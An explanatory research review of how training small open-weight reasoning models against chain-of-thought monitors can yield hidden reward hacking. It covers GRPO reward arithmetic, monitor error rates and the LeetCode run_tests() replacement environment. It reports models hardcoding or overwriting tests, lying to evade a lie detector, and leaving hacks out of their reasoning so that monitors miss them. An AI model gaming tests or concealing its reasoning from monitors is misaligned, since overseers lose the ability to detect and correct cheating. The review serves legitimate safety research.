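# Training small reasoning models against chain-of-thought monitors, and the hidden reward hacking that can follow

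## Hidden reward hacking and why it is studied in small models

Hidden reward hacking is a training failure in which a language model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring, but the reasoning it writes before its answer gives no sign of this. It matters to AI safety because reading that reasoning is one way to notice that a model is cheating. Researchers outside the large AI companies have begun to produce the failure on purpose in open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Most of these models are small by current standards, with 4 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers set by training).

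A model's chain of thought, or CoT, is the text it writes before its final answer. A CoT monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads this text and judges whether the model is cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes CoT monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call it a fragile opportunity and say that researchers do not yet understand well which training pressures degrade it, or how much pressure it takes.

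### A model that copies the answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the experiments here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. For code, the score usually comes from running tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that the method assumes a model that passes the check has done the task.

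Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the vowels in a word, and the prompt shows two tests, which require 3 for "banana" and 0 for "sky". An honest program counts the vowels. Another program returns 3 for "banana" and 0 for everything else, which programmers call hardcoding. It passes both tests without counting anything, but it would fail a third test with the word "orange". Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built a training environment like this from a public collection of short Python exercises, with two tests in the prompt and a third held back.

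In that environment, the task reward, the flawed score used in training, depends only on the two visible tests. The true reward depends on all three tests, and the researchers use it only to measure behaviour. An answer is a reward hack if it earns the task reward but not the true reward. Khalifa and colleagues write the same condition as R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0, where R_proxy is the task reward. The hacking rate is the share of answers that are reward hacks.

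This definition is mechanical, so it also catches some honest answers that fail a hidden test because of an ordinary bug. The open research group EleutherAI trained models on coding problems with deliberately weak checkers, and its post *Investigating reward hacking* reports that many of the apparent hacks in one run were honest but buggy attempts. To identify definite cheating on standard coding problems, Khalifa and colleagues had a language model check each solution for values copied from the visible tests.

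Hardcoding also occurs in the most capable systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that current agents hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work, and that the evaluator METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts on tasks from an early version of one benchmark. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. A CoT monitor can look for such rationales as long as models keep writing them.

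Developers can also use the monitor during training, by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flags the reasoning. In 2025, researchers at one of the companies that train the most capable models found that such a penalty can suppress the visible evidence of cheating faster than the cheating itself, as Zhou and Tao (2026) report in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*.

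### Four outcomes

Answers that pass the visible tests fall into four cases, depending on whether the answer is honest or a hack and whether the reasoning before it shows which.

| | Reasoning reveals how the model got the answer | Reasoning does not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest answer** | The monitor can see real work | The monitor sees little, though nothing is wrong |
| **Hack** | Overt hacking, which the monitor can flag | Obfuscated hacking |

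Obfuscated hacking is only the bottom right cell, where the model hacks and the monitor cannot tell from its reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) makes the same distinction, using the terms "explicit" and "implicit" hacks. In its opening example, the ID number of a maths problem gives away the answer, and the model uses the number without mentioning it.

A monitor penalty pushes a model away from hacking openly in its chain of thought. The model can switch to honest work or to obfuscated hacking, where it still hacks but its chain of thought no longer reveals it. The monitor raises fewer flags in both cases. Telling them apart requires the true reward, which shows whether the model still hacks, and monitor recall, the share of actual hacks that the monitor flags.

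The boundary between the columns depends on the monitor. Anwar and colleagues formally define a CoT monitor as one that sees the prompt and the reasoning but not the final answer. They compare practical monitors with an ideal one that knows exactly how the model turns reasoning into answers. A practical monitor can misread what the reasoning implies about the coming answer (the information gap) or misjudge whether such an answer would be a hack (elicitation error). They expect elicitation error to dominate with current models. A stronger monitor can therefore catch some obfuscated hacking that a weaker one misses, so a hacking result is hard to interpret without knowing which monitor missed the hacking.

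Some authors use "obfuscation" more broadly. *The Obfuscation Atlas* also studies models that hardcode tests, but its detector is a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations instead of its text. Its taxonomy has one honest outcome and two kinds of obfuscation, and these three categories do not match the cells above.

### Incomplete, illegible and deceptive reasoning

Several other defects of reasoning are easy to confuse with obfuscated hacking. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish legibility (whether a person can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer). They distinguish both from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used. Reasoning can be easy to read and still omit most of what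 the answer needed. On scales from 0 to 4, the coding model that Anwar and colleagues trained on task reward alone scored 4.0 for legibility and 0.81 for coverage.

Low coverage only means that the reasoning is incomplete, and either an honest answer or a hack can follow it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes coding runs in which the reasoning of two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, shrank to short, uninformative text. In other runs, the same models stayed verbose and drafted their solution in the reasoning, and the monitor correctly flagged the hacks. A hack that follows a few uninformative words belongs in the bottom right cell, as does one that follows a page of plausible working, because the monitor misses both. The cell does not show how the reasoning became uninformative. Determining that requires comparing training runs with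 and without the penalty.

Models can reason unfaithfully without cheating. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument for each answer. At least one of those arguments is wrong, but there was no flawed test to exploit.

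Illegible reasoning is text that a reader cannot follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and some other models often mixed nonsensical phrases and stray characters into their reasoning before giving coherent answers. How common this is remains in dispute. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test through a different hosting company and got an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% scored above 7 in the original. A developer can see when text is garbled and treat it with suspicion, but obfuscated hacking is harder to notice when the reasoning reads well.

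The term "hidden reward hacking" also does not imply that a model intends to deceive anyone. Zhou and Tao say their labels describe observable test outcomes, and the same caution applies to every hacking rate based on tests. Rogero describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader, but that hacking is visible, because a monitor can read the stated intent in their reasoning.

### Why outsiders rebuild the experiment

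*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, which reports a reproduction on open models, notes that earlier demonstrations had come only from closed internal infrastructure. Outsiders could not rerun the training with a smaller penalty, a different random seed or a better monitor, or look inside the resulting model. Khalifa and colleagues describe a similar problem with frontier coding environments generally. The true reward is expensive, depends on judgement and is kept behind private infrastructure, so nobody outside can trace a hack to a particular training decision.

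The UK AI Security Institute met the same obstacle when studying Anthropic's report that models which learned to reward hack in its production environments went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. Golechha, Black and Bloom explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that they had neither the weights of Anthropic's Claude models nor the details of its environments and later training stages. They could not tell whether the result held elsewhere, and they call this a blocker for follow-up work. They therefore built a model organism, a model made to show a problem so that researchers can study it. They chose the Olmo 3 family because its developers have published every stage of its training, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models because these are more capable and the institute could still train them.

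In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests, with code for computing the main score. These help outsiders measure a finished model but don't let them repeat the training that produced it.

Such repeats have practical value because companies have accidentally put pressure on chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three incidents at Anthropic, the largest of which exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models. OpenAI disclosed that graders could see the reasoning in part of the training of several of its own models; for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading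 CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, but could not rule it out. Ruling it out would require knowing how much training it takes for weak pressure to damage monitorability, and comparing that with how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer thought it plausible that even a minute fraction of that training exceeded what almost any research on the question had used. Open experiments can measure how damage depends on pressure, at least at their own scale.

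Researchers use models of this size mostly to limit costs. EleutherAI mainly used models with 8 and 14 billion parameters because they were fairly good at coding and fit its compute budget, but it still struggled to get them to learn to reward hack through reinforcement learning.

### What counts as a small reasoning model

The label "small reasoning model" covers different kinds of model. Anwar and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests, and they write out reasoning because the experimenter tells them to think first. Zhou and Tao enforce this by taking away reward from any answer that doesn't open with a marked stretch of reasoning of at least 200 characters and 40 words.

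Other small models are distilled reasoners, trained on reasoning that a larger reasoning model wrote. Anwar and colleagues use one distilled from a DeepSeek model in their additional tests. GPT-OSS-20b is different again because OpenAI released it as a reasoning model in its own right.

The difference could affect the results. Zhou and Tao observe that hardcoding makes a short, correct-looking answer available at the start of the reasoning. A model that hacks this way hardly needs its chain of thought, so it probably loses little by leaving the hack out of it. That may not be true of a model that has to reason at length to find its exploit, and results from an instruction-tuned model on a beginner's Python exercise are weak evidence about that case.

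The experiments address two questions. The first is whether the effect reproduces, with a small open model trained on a flawed task reward and a monitor penalty continuing to hack while monitor recall falls. The second is whether it matters how the model got there. Reward can favour obfuscated hacking among the model's own samples, which is discovered concealment, or researchers can write disguised reasoning in advance and fine-tune a model to copy it, which is imitation. Imitation is an easier way to produce a test case for a monitor, because getting a model to hack under reward is slow and unreliable. But if the copies differ from models that arrived at disguise under reward, a monitor or probe that succeeds on the copies could still fail on those models. The question also arises outside the laboratory. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier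 ones, so a later model could inherit uninformative reasoning that it did not learn from a penalty.

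## Why penalising visible reasoning can reward concealment

A model can avoid a monitor penalty by changing only its reasoning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) concludes that using monitors in training can suppress reward hacking but also risks teaching evasion. Either can happen because reinforcement learning applies a single reward to everything the model wrote.

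### One reward for reasoning and answer

Write x for the prompt, z for the chain of thought and o for the answer. With a monitor penalty, the training reward is

R = R_task(o) − λ·m(z)

Here R_task is the task reward (1 or 0), m(z) is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 if not, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The answer depends on the reasoning before it, so the probability π of the whole response is a product:

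π(z, o | x) = π(z | x) · π(o | x, z)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward, J. Each possible response contributes its reward multiplied by its probability, and only the probability depends on the parameters. The gradient of J, which is the direction of change that raises J fastest, is therefore a sum of R·∇π over all responses. Since ∇π equals π·∇log π, this sum is an average over the model's own samples:

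∇J = E[ R · ∇log π(z | x) ] + E[ R · ∇log π(o | x, z) ]

In the policy gradient, the same reward R multiplies the reasoning term and the answer term, so a high reward makes both more likely, regardless of which one led to the reward.

Putting the two parts of the reward into this formula shows where the penalty acts. For any given piece of reasoning, m(z) is a constant. The average of ∇log π(o | x, z) over all possible answers is zero, because their probabilities always add up to 1. The penalty therefore drops out of the second term:

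∇J = E[ (R_task(o) − λ·m(z)) · ∇log π(z | x) ] + E[ R_task(o) · ∇log π(o | x, z) ]

On average, the penalty makes flagged reasoning less likely, but only the flawed tests directly affect which answer the model learns to give after a given piece of reasoning. The penalty can still reduce hacking indirectly. If hacks mostly follow flagged reasoning, less of that reasoning means fewer hacks. The same parameters also produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a change in one can affect the other.

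If the monitor also read the answer, training would put direct pressure on the answer, but the problem would remain because that pressure would still affect only what the monitor recognises. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* cites evidence that monitors that read only outputs may fail in the same way.

### How GRPO compares attempts

GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), estimates this gradient from a group of responses to the same prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. Every token (a word or part of a word) in the response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning or the answer.

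An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second model. An advantage is therefore only relative, as explained in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and a mediocre response gets a positive advantage if the rest of its group did worse.

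Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the average gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient up to a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training optimises, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose leaving out this step in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. In their variant, Dr. GRPO, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. The example below uses this simpler form.

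### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard coding problem. Five fail without hacking and get a reward of 0. Two hack openly, and the monitor flags both. The last also hacks, but the monitor cannot tell from its reasoning, so it gets a reward of 1. The table gives the attempts' advantages for four penalty sizes.

| Penalty λ | Group mean | Each honest failure (5) | Each open hack (2) | Concealed hack (1) |
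|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 | +0.625 | +0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.225 | −0.225 | +0.175 | +0.775 |
| 1 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.875 |
| 2 | −0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +1.125 |

Without a penalty, training reinforces all three hacks equally. A penalty of 0.6 leaves each open hack with a reward of 0.4. This is still above the group mean, so training still reinforces open hacking, but much less than the concealed hack. At a penalty of 1, an open hack gets the same reward as an honest failure, and training reinforces only the concealed hack.

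The concealed hack earns a reward of 1 in every row, but its advantage grows with the penalty because the penalty lowers the group mean. The gap between a concealed and an open hack is always λ.

Anwar and colleagues used rewards that correspond to the bottom row. In their coding environment, passing the visible tests paid 1, while the monitor added 1 if it saw no hacking and subtracted 1 if it did. A flag therefore cost two points, twice what the tests could pay. (The extra point for satisfying the monitor makes no difference here, because it raises every reward equally and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean.)

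With a penalty that large, honest failures have a positive advantage, and the advantages of the three hacks sum to −0.625. Hacking may well fall at first, but the concealed hack still has the highest advantage in the group. Its share of the samples should therefore grow, and total hacking can then rise again.

A small penalty can instead reinforce open hacks at first and discourage them later. In this group, an open hack's advantage is (5 − 6λ)/8, which is positive when λ is below about 0.83. As concealed hacks spread, the group mean rises and open hacks fall below it. If five of the eight attempts were concealed hacks, two were open and one failed, a penalty of 0.6 would give each open hack an advantage of −0.325. The monitor's flags could therefore increase early in training and disappear later without the model doing honest work at any stage.

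Standard GRPO, which keeps the division, reinforces a rare concealed hack even more strongly. The hack's advantage in this group is about 1.29 with no penalty and 2.65 with a penalty of 1. Liu and colleagues call the general effect a difficulty bias, which gives extra weight to problems where nearly every attempt earns the same reward. They also found that GRPO divides each response's update by its length, so shorter successful responses get a larger update per token. This could favour brief reasoning, which usually gives a monitor less to read.

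### What the model has to sample

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces. Liu and colleagues note that if a model never samples a correct solution to a mathematics problem, there is no reward signal and training cannot improve it. They check for this by measuring how often a model solves a problem at least once in eight attempts. Likewise, training can reinforce honest solutions or concealed hacks only if the model sometimes produces them.

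Suppose one of the five honest failures had been an honest success. With a penalty of 1, the group mean is 0.25, and the honest solution and the concealed hack both have an advantage of +0.75, because both pass the visible tests and the monitor flags neither. Each sample of either kind is reinforced equally, so whichever kind the model already produces more often gets more reinforcement in total. Small additional reward terms can break the tie. Zhou and Tao, for example, subtract a small penalty for code length, which favours the shorter program.

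If a problem is too hard, the model rarely or never produces an honest solution, so it cannot satisfy both parts of the reward by working honestly. Zhou and Tao report from earlier work that conflicting rewards can preserve an unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it.

Suppose instead that the group contains six honest failures and two open hacks, with no concealed hacks or honest successes. With a penalty of 1, every response earns 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. At this penalty, an attempt succeeds if it passes the tests without a flag. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

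That formula shows that even rare concealed hacks can matter. Suppose 1% of attempts are concealed hacks and none are honest successes. With groups of eight, the size Zhou and Tao use, about 92% of groups would be silent, but one pass through their 400 training prompts would still yield about 31 groups containing a concealed hack. In nearly all of those, a single concealed hack would be the only response with a positive advantage. Larger groups are more likely to contain one. At the same 1% rate, the chance is about 15% for a group of 16, as in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, and about 47% for a group of 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

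A group made up of honest failures and open hacks provides a training signal unless the penalty is exactly 1. A penalty of 0.6 gives the two open hacks an advantage of +0.3, so the model learns to hack openly. A penalty of 2 gives the hacks an advantage of −0.75 and the failures +0.25, so the model learns to fail honestly instead of hacking.

Standard GRPO is less sensitive to the penalty in this situation. Open hacks earn 1 − λ and everything else earns 0, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 − λ. A penalty of 0.9 then gives open hacks the same advantage as no penalty.

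Assuming a monitor that flags every open hack and nothing else, the cases are:

| Besides honest failures and open hacks, the model samples | Training favours most |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Open hacking if λ is below 1, nothing if λ is 1, honest failure if λ is above 1 |
| Honest solutions | Honest solutions |
| Concealed hacks | Concealed hacking |
| Honest solutions and concealed hacks | Both equally, so the more common kind gets more reinforcement |

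Training done before the penalty starts can change which row applies. Anwar and colleagues first fine-tuned their coding model on a small set of hacks so that it would explore them. The data contained only code, with no reasoning. The model could therefore have learned to produce hacks without learning to announce them. If so, it could probably already produce some concealed hacks when reinforcement learning began.

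### Monitor errors and the size of the penalty

Real monitors miss some hacks and flag some honest work. Let q be the probability that the monitor flags a particular kind of hack, and f the probability that it flags honest reasoning. The average rewards are 1 − λq for the hack, 1 − λf for an honest solution and −λf for an honest failure.

An honest solution therefore earns more reward than the hack whenever q is greater than f, even if the penalty is small. An honest failure earns more than the hack only if λ(q − f) exceeds 1, which is harder to achieve. If the monitor catches 70% of open hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest reasoning, the penalty λ must be larger than about 1.54. If the monitor flags a concealed hack no more often than honest work, no penalty can make honest work earn more than the hack.

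If the monitor flags honest reasoning more often than concealed hacks, hacking earns more reward than solving the problem, and a larger penalty widens the difference. Making the monitor more lenient doesn't necessarily help. When Anwar and colleagues tried this in runs that also included another reward term, the false positive rate fell somewhat, but the monitor missed correspondingly more hacks.

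The value of q also depends on which hacks the model produces, so a monitor's average recall before training can be misleading. The clearest evidence comes from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), although it used a probe-based lie detector and not a CoT monitor. Its dataset contains about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's assistant about recent problems, and the assistant either admits or denies that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

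Cundy and Gleave assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. They used these values to generate preferences between responses, trained a reward model on the preferences, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against that reward model. If the detector catches a lie with probability q, the lie has an average value of 2 − 3q, which is below the truth's value of 1 when q exceeds one third. If all lies were equally easy to detect, a detector that caught 57% of them should have been enough to give the truth a higher average value than a lie.

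However, a model trained with GRPO against a detector of that strength lied in 93% of its responses, compared with 8% when the detector caught 95% of lies. Models shifted abruptly to overwhelming deception once the detection rate fell below about 70%. A plausible explanation is that GRPO concentrates on the lies that the detector misses, for which q is close to 0 and each lie is worth nearly 2. Cundy and Gleave did find that the trained models evaded the detector used in training with very high probability.

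They also tested whether the model needs to sample its own responses for this to happen. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses written in advance, so the model gets no feedback on its own new attempts. With the same preference data, DPO kept deception below 25% for realistic detectors. This fits their explanation that a model trained with GRPO gets direct feedback on which of its attempts escape detection. Giving GRPO a stronger reward model, with access to the true reward values, generally produced more deception at a given detection rate. A stronger KL penalty, which holds the model closer to a reference model, made honest outcomes more likely.

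These results support the predictions about sampling and monitor errors, but the incentives differed from those in the coding example. The model could always answer truthfully because the facts were in the prompt, but an undetected lie earned twice the reward. In the coding example, an honest solution earns the same reward as a concealed hack but may be beyond the model's ability. The detection rate at which models shift from honesty to evasion will probably also differ, as Cundy and Gleave expect even for other datasets of the same kind.

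With a yes-or-no flag, a reward like R above also treats a response just under the monitor's threshold the same as one far below it, so the model has no further incentive to lower its score. Many of the lies that got past Cundy and Gleave's detector still scored much higher on it than truthful answers did. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. A stricter monitor may therefore still catch hacking that a model learned while training against a lenient one, as long as the model isn't also trained against the stricter one.

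Penalty sizes are hard to compare across experiments because not every penalty is a fixed amount. Zhou and Tao's main penalties depend on how suspicious a response is compared with the rest of its group, and apply only to responses more suspicious than the group's average. Their coefficient of 1 therefore doesn't correspond to a deduction of one point of task reward. Within a single set-up, larger penalties seem to help. Zhou and Tao note that in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, evasion was common when the KL penalty was weak, and honesty appeared once the KL and detector penalties were high enough.

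### Hacks that need written reasoning

The calculations so far assume that a model can hack equally well whatever it writes in its reasoning. This is nearly true of hardcoding and seems true of some other hacks. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, models sometimes wrote up to three times a stated word limit while their reasoning mostly discussed staying within it.

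When a hack takes pages of reasoning, reasoning that hides it from the monitor may also be less useful to the model, causing concealment to fail more often. Suppose that a concealed attempt succeeds with probability s, and that an open hack always succeeds but is always flagged and given a penalty λ. Concealment then earns a higher average reward only when s is greater than 1 − λ. With a penalty of 0.6, for example, it must succeed more than 40% of the time. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, and at a penalty of 1 any chance of success is enough.

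Anwar and colleagues measured this loss of performance in a separate experiment with simple equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044. In early tests, models with about 3 billion parameters needed to write out their reasoning to solve these. They then rewarded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for answering correctly when its reasoning led a monitor to predict a wrong answer. The monitor came to reject almost all of the model's reasoning, but the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%.

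The 7-billion-parameter version of the same model fooled the monitor almost completely without the same trade-off. This suggests that concealment involves less of a trade-off when a model can do more of the task without writing it down, although two models from one family are weak evidence for that. Unlike with a normal monitor penalty, clear, correct reasoning always lost the monitor reward in this experiment, so the model had no honest way to earn both rewards. The experiment therefore measures what models give up by concealing their reasoning, but provides little evidence of how often they would choose concealment over an honest solution.

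### Concealment without a wish to deceive

The policy gradient depends on the responses the model samples, their probabilities and their rewards. It contains no term for the model's knowledge or goals. In Zhou and Tao's experiments, the model never receives the monitor's score or identity as an input, so the monitor affects the model only by changing its parameter updates.

A concealed hack can first appear by accident. Because sampling is random, a model that usually mentions its hardcoding will sometimes leave it out. This omission doesn't affect the reward unless there is a penalty for visible hacking, in which case it raises the reward by up to λ and training makes similar responses more common. After enough updates, the omission becomes systematic, even if no individual response involved a plan to hide anything.

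This does not rule out deliberate concealment by models that understand their situation. A model that recognised the monitor and hid its hacking on purpose would probably produce concealed hacks more often in its early samples, so training would reinforce them sooner. But each one would receive the same reward and update as a hack that went unmentioned by accident, so the rewards and updates cannot show whether the concealment was deliberate.

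## Building a test in which a small model can cheat

To test whether a monitor penalty produces obfuscated hacking, researchers need a task with a known flaw, a true reward kept out of training, a way for the model to find the flaw, a monitor, and control runs without the monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) published an environment with these parts in *Steering RL Training*. They train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems from LeetCode.

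### The parts of the experiment

Researchers have to know the flaw in advance to label hacks reliably. In the LeetCode environment, a function called `run_tests()` contains the tests, and the prompt mentions that this function will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines its own `run_tests()`, that version replaces the real one, and the answer only has to pass tests the model wrote. A researcher could accidentally create this flaw by loading the tests before running the model's code.

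An honest solution should earn at least as much as a hack. Some earlier experiments suggested a wrong answer to the model or gave it incorrect tests, and a model that followed them may just have been obeying instructions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which uses the same kind of set-up, gives 3 points for passing either the real tests or the model's own, and 0.5 for code that compiles. Hacking is easier than solving the problem, but it never earns more.

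The true reward comes from running the real tests separately. Wong and colleagues also check whether the answer replaced the test function, which gives five kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Passes the real tests | Replaces the test function | Rewarded for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct, with attempted hack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward hack | No | Yes, and passes its own tests | Yes |
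| Attempted hack | No | Yes, but fails its own tests | No |
| Incorrect | No | No | No |

These labels are cleaner than those from a design with a hidden test, because a genuine attempt with a bug fails the real tests and earns no reward for them.

Researchers have to specify whether the monitor reads the chain of thought, the answer or the model's activations, and how it affects training. Wong and colleagues compare a penalty, which lowers the reward of flagged answers, with screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the update.

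The control runs show what the monitor changed. Testing the model before training gives its starting rate of hacking. Training it with the flaw removed shows whether ordinary coding practice also leads to hacking. Training it with the flaw but no monitor shows how much it hacks, and what its reasoning looks like, when nothing penalises either.

### Ways of getting a model to hack

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen hacks that the model samples, so experimenters either wait for the model to find the flaw or help it do so. The kind of help they give affects which behaviors they can say "emerged".

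The LeetCode environment relies on the model discovering the hack by chance. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so at that rate an attempt would appear about once every four or five steps, often enough for training to build on. The low starting rate is good evidence that reward produced the habit of hacking, though the prompt gives a small clue by naming the function.

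Other models behave differently when given the same flaw. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems and allowed them to rewrite `run_tests()`, but did not prompt them to. From the first step, the models tried to replace the tests in a large fraction of their answers. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote real checks that their own solutions could not pass. The attempts became less common after about 10 steps, then returned after about 25 with tests that passed trivially. Both models followed this pattern in all five seeds. They already tended to rewrite tests before training, and training selected the rewrites that worked. A starting rate therefore applies only to one model with one prompt, and researchers have to measure it again when they change either.

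Whether a model finds a hack by chance also depends on how hard the problems are. When Wu and Tang used easier ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and hacking never returned, although it still did in Llama-3.2-3B. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that two much larger models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, found their first hacks fairly easily with no information about the flaws. But they had arranged the tasks in a curriculum to encourage exploration, and Kimi still never found a hack in one of the environments. The Qwen models that EleutherAI trained learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

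Models discover hacks much more reliably when the prompt contains a hint. Golechha and colleagues described three hacks in the system prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS, still learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. This shows that reward can override an instruction, but the models didn't have to discover the hacks themselves. If the prompt asks for hacks, as in EleutherAI's faster runs, the result is even weaker evidence, because a model that hacks is following its instructions.

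Researchers can also fine-tune the model on a few examples of hacking before reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues did this in their Python environment, while in their mathematics environment they put hints in the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking resurfaced during reinforcement learning even when hacks made up only 1% of the fine-tuning data. Researchers who do this can't claim that hacking emerged from reward, because the model had already learned it by imitation.

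Another option is to fine-tune the model on documents that describe the flaw without demonstrating it in the task. Golechha and colleagues generated about 70,000 synthetic news articles, research papers and blog posts about their three hacks. The models learned the facts but mostly hacked no more often than before. Both Olmo models then learned to hack in both seeds during reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt, but neither GPT-OSS model did. With both the documents and prompt hints, all four models learned to hack.

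The documents are a plausible stand-in for what a model might read about reward hacking on the internet, so training on them is closer to natural discovery than putting a hint in every prompt. Still, the researchers didn't mix in ordinary text, and they had to adjust the reinforcement learning to encourage exploration. Training on the documents also raised the scores of Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on tests of general misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Researchers who measure their baseline before the document training would wrongly attribute that increase to reward.

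Helping a model hack is less of a problem in a study of hidden reasoning than in a study of hacking itself. If the claim is that concealment emerged under a penalty, the source of the hacks matters less, provided that the hints, examples or documents did not also teach the model to leave hacks out of its reasoning. Even examples that contain only code, like those of Anwar and colleagues, may make unmentioned hacks more likely, which is another reason to train the same fine-tuned model without the penalty for comparison.

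### Results from the LeetCode environment

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on medium and hard problems. They count a run as having hacked once hacks outnumber correct answers in a training step. Every unmonitored run they observed reached this point within about 80 to 100 steps, or roughly 20,000 to 26,000 answers.

After training, 79% of the model's answers in evaluation were reward hacks. Another 14% solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway, so about 93% of answers interfered with the tests. The rate of hacking was about 0% both before training and after training with the flaw removed. For the evaluation, the researchers changed the test function's name to one of ten similar names, so the model could not succeed by always writing a function called `run_tests()`.

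The model may not always have understood what it was doing. In one variation, the researchers explained in the prompt that the function raises an error when a test fails, and the hacking rate after training was only about 21%. The lower rate could be chance, since they ran each variation once, or it could mean that some of the original hacking came from confusion about the function's purpose. Even if the model was confused, the reward was unearned, so those answers still meet the definition of a reward hack.

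They then trained with monitors, using three seeds for each combination. The penalty equaled the reward for passing the tests. With a monitor that had access to the true labels, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and rose to 0.9% under screening. Both versions solved more problems than the model trained without the flaw. This surprised the researchers, and they could not explain it.

Screening removed every full hack, but training still rewarded correct answers that also replaced the test function, because the monitor didn't flag them. Attempts to replace the function therefore persisted and increased, and a few became full hacks. Screening only withholds reinforcement from a hack, whereas a penalty discourages it.

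The researchers also flipped some of the true labels at random to imitate a less accurate monitor. With a penalty and 90% accuracy, one of three runs hacked and the average hacking rate was 15%. A simple calculation suggests why this case was close. Suppose the monitor mislabels a share e of answers, the model can solve a share s of the problems, passing the tests adds 1 to the reward, and a flag subtracts 1. The average reward is then e for a hack and s − e for an honest attempt, so hacking is rewarded more when e is more than half of s. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a later paper by the same researchers, gives a starting solve rate of 20% in its version of the environment. At that rate, hacking and honest attempts get the same average reward under a monitor with 90% accuracy, and honest attempts get more as the model learns to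 solve more problems.

The more realistic monitors also worked better with a penalty:

| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | No run hacked | 1 of 3 runs hacked |
| Language model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Some protection | 2 of 3 runs hacked |

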